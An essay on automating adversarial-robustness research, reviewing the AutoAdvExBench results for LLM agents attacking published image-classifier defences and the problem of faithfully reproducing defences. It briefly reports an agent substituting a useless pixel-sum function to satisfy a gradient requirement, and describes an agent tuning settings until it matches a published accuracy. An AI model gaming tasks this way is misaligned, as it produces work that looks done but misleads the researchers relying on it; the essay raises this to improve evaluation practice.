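A single label of success or failure reveals little about a defence. Sharma and colleagues, for example, count the defensive distillation paper as a failure because they found no public artefact, although Carlini had published code for training distilled networks years earlier. Carlini, Rando and colleagues include the same paper among their 46 successes, even though Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2016 that the defence wasn't robust. None of the five surveys in the table tested whether a defence withstands a stronger attack than the published one, so their percentages don't measure how many defences work.

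### What AI agents managed in early 2025

*AutoAdvExBench* tested whether AI systems could break these defences on their own. The 46 papers supplied 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences exist in more than one version. For each implementation, a language model received the code and 1,000 images, and had to return altered versions of the images that differed from the originals by no more than a fixed amount (0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm for MNIST). An attempt succeeded if the defence's accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the originals.

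The models worked as agents, meaning that they could read and write files, run programs and choose their next action after seeing the results. Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps. The agent first had to write a version of the classifier that takes an image and returns class probabilities, then make it possible to compute useful gradients, then run FGSM, and finally extend this to an iterated attack. The table shows how many of the 51 implementations each model got through each step:

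| Step | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working classifier | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Useful gradients | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Iterated attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The best agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, therefore succeeded on 11 of 51, which the paper gives as 21%. It failed on 20 of the defences at the first step, which comes before any attack. Old software was again a large part of the problem. No model broke any of the 16 implementations written for TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

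The agents did much better on 24 defences from a Google course on evaluating robustness. These also come from the research literature, but were rewritten for the course to be short and easy to analyse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of them (75%). The paper's headline figure for the same model on the real code is 13%, but its text gives 6 of 51 (12%) and a chart gives 9 of 51 (18%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than 3.5 on the real code but broke only 13 of the 24 simplified defences.

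Nobody could score 100% on the real defences, because some of them are robust. The best attack on TRADES lowered its accuracy from 85.4% to 57.2%, close to the published 56.6%. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but a perfect attack would probably have failed too.

Sabre allows a direct comparison between AI agents and an expert, Carlini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of the first release from 99.8% to 3.1%, nearly as low as Carlini had managed by hand. On the second version, which rounds the pixels, no agent got accuracy below 99.2%. Carlini's attack had succeeded on 21% of MNIST images, a rate that would also have missed the benchmark's threshold. On the third version, Claude reduced accuracy to 18.6%, while Carlini had reduced it to 0%.

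All these results date from March 2025. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones in the table, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an agent could do now.

They also measure attacking more than reproducing, because people had already found the code, repaired the software environment and checked that the defence ran. The benchmark doesn't show whether an agent could have reproduced any of the other 165 papers, or rebuilt a defence from its description. Giving the agents the paper as well as the code didn't help and sometimes led to worse results, apparently because they got stuck before the description became useful. CORE-Bench, which Carlini and colleagues mention, is closer to the task because it tests whether a model can reproduce research code.

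### What becomes cheap

An attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in 2025, far less than an expert's time. At that price, a program can do work on MNIST that people tend to skip. It can train dozens of copies from different random seeds and measure how much their results vary, instead of comparing one copy with one published figure. It can also vary every setting the paper doesn't specify.

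Part of the work of reproducing a defence needs no language model. Landseer keeps a record for each tool of the code's source, the published result, the reproduced result and the inputs the tool requires. It can repeat experiments with new seeds, and when two experiments share their early stages, it runs those stages only once. Its developers used GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, to help replicate some of the defences, and checked all the generated code by hand.

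Many tests of an evaluation are easy to automate too. A short program can check that every attacked image stays within the budget and that multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change the result. It can also repeat the attack at a budget of 0.5, where no MNIST classifier can exceed 11.35% robust accuracy. An agent could run these tests on every copy, including the ones whose results look right.

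### Whether the copy is faithful

Carlini and colleagues chose attacks as a task for AI partly because a program can verify the result. If the changed images are within the budget and the defence mislabels them, the attack has worked, whatever method the agent used. There is no equivalent test for a re-implemented defence, which can run without errors, reach the published clean accuracy and still differ from the original in a setting that matters, such as weight decay or the scale of the pixels.

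Two failures in *AutoAdvExBench* show why the work is difficult. One agent needed a gradient for an operation that had none, so it wrote a function that returned the sum of the image's pixels. The program then technically had a gradient, but it was useless for finding adversarial examples. In other cases, agents rebuilt a randomised defence correctly but didn't realise it, because their version's outputs didn't exactly match the original's. A randomised defence gives slightly different outputs each time it runs, so an exact match is the wrong test.

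Training more copies of a defence doesn't help if the agent has misread the paper, because every copy has the same mistake, and their close agreement may make the result look more certain than it is. GPT-4's first draft of AI-Guardian had an error of this kind in its training code. Asking another agent to write a second version may help less than asking another person, since two agents running the same language model are likely to misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

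An agent told to reach a published figure of 89% can keep changing the number of epochs, the learning rate and the attack until it gets that result. The match would then show only that some combination of settings produces that number. People can do the same, but an agent can try hundreds of combinations overnight.

A safer procedure would not show the agent the published accuracy under attack until its code and settings are final. The agent would also list every detail it had to guess, with the passage of the paper that left it unclear, and train copies of the defence with several plausible values for each. If the original weights are public, the agent can also test the new code with them, though this doesn't check the training. Someone who knows the method still has to read the list and decide which guesses could change the defence.
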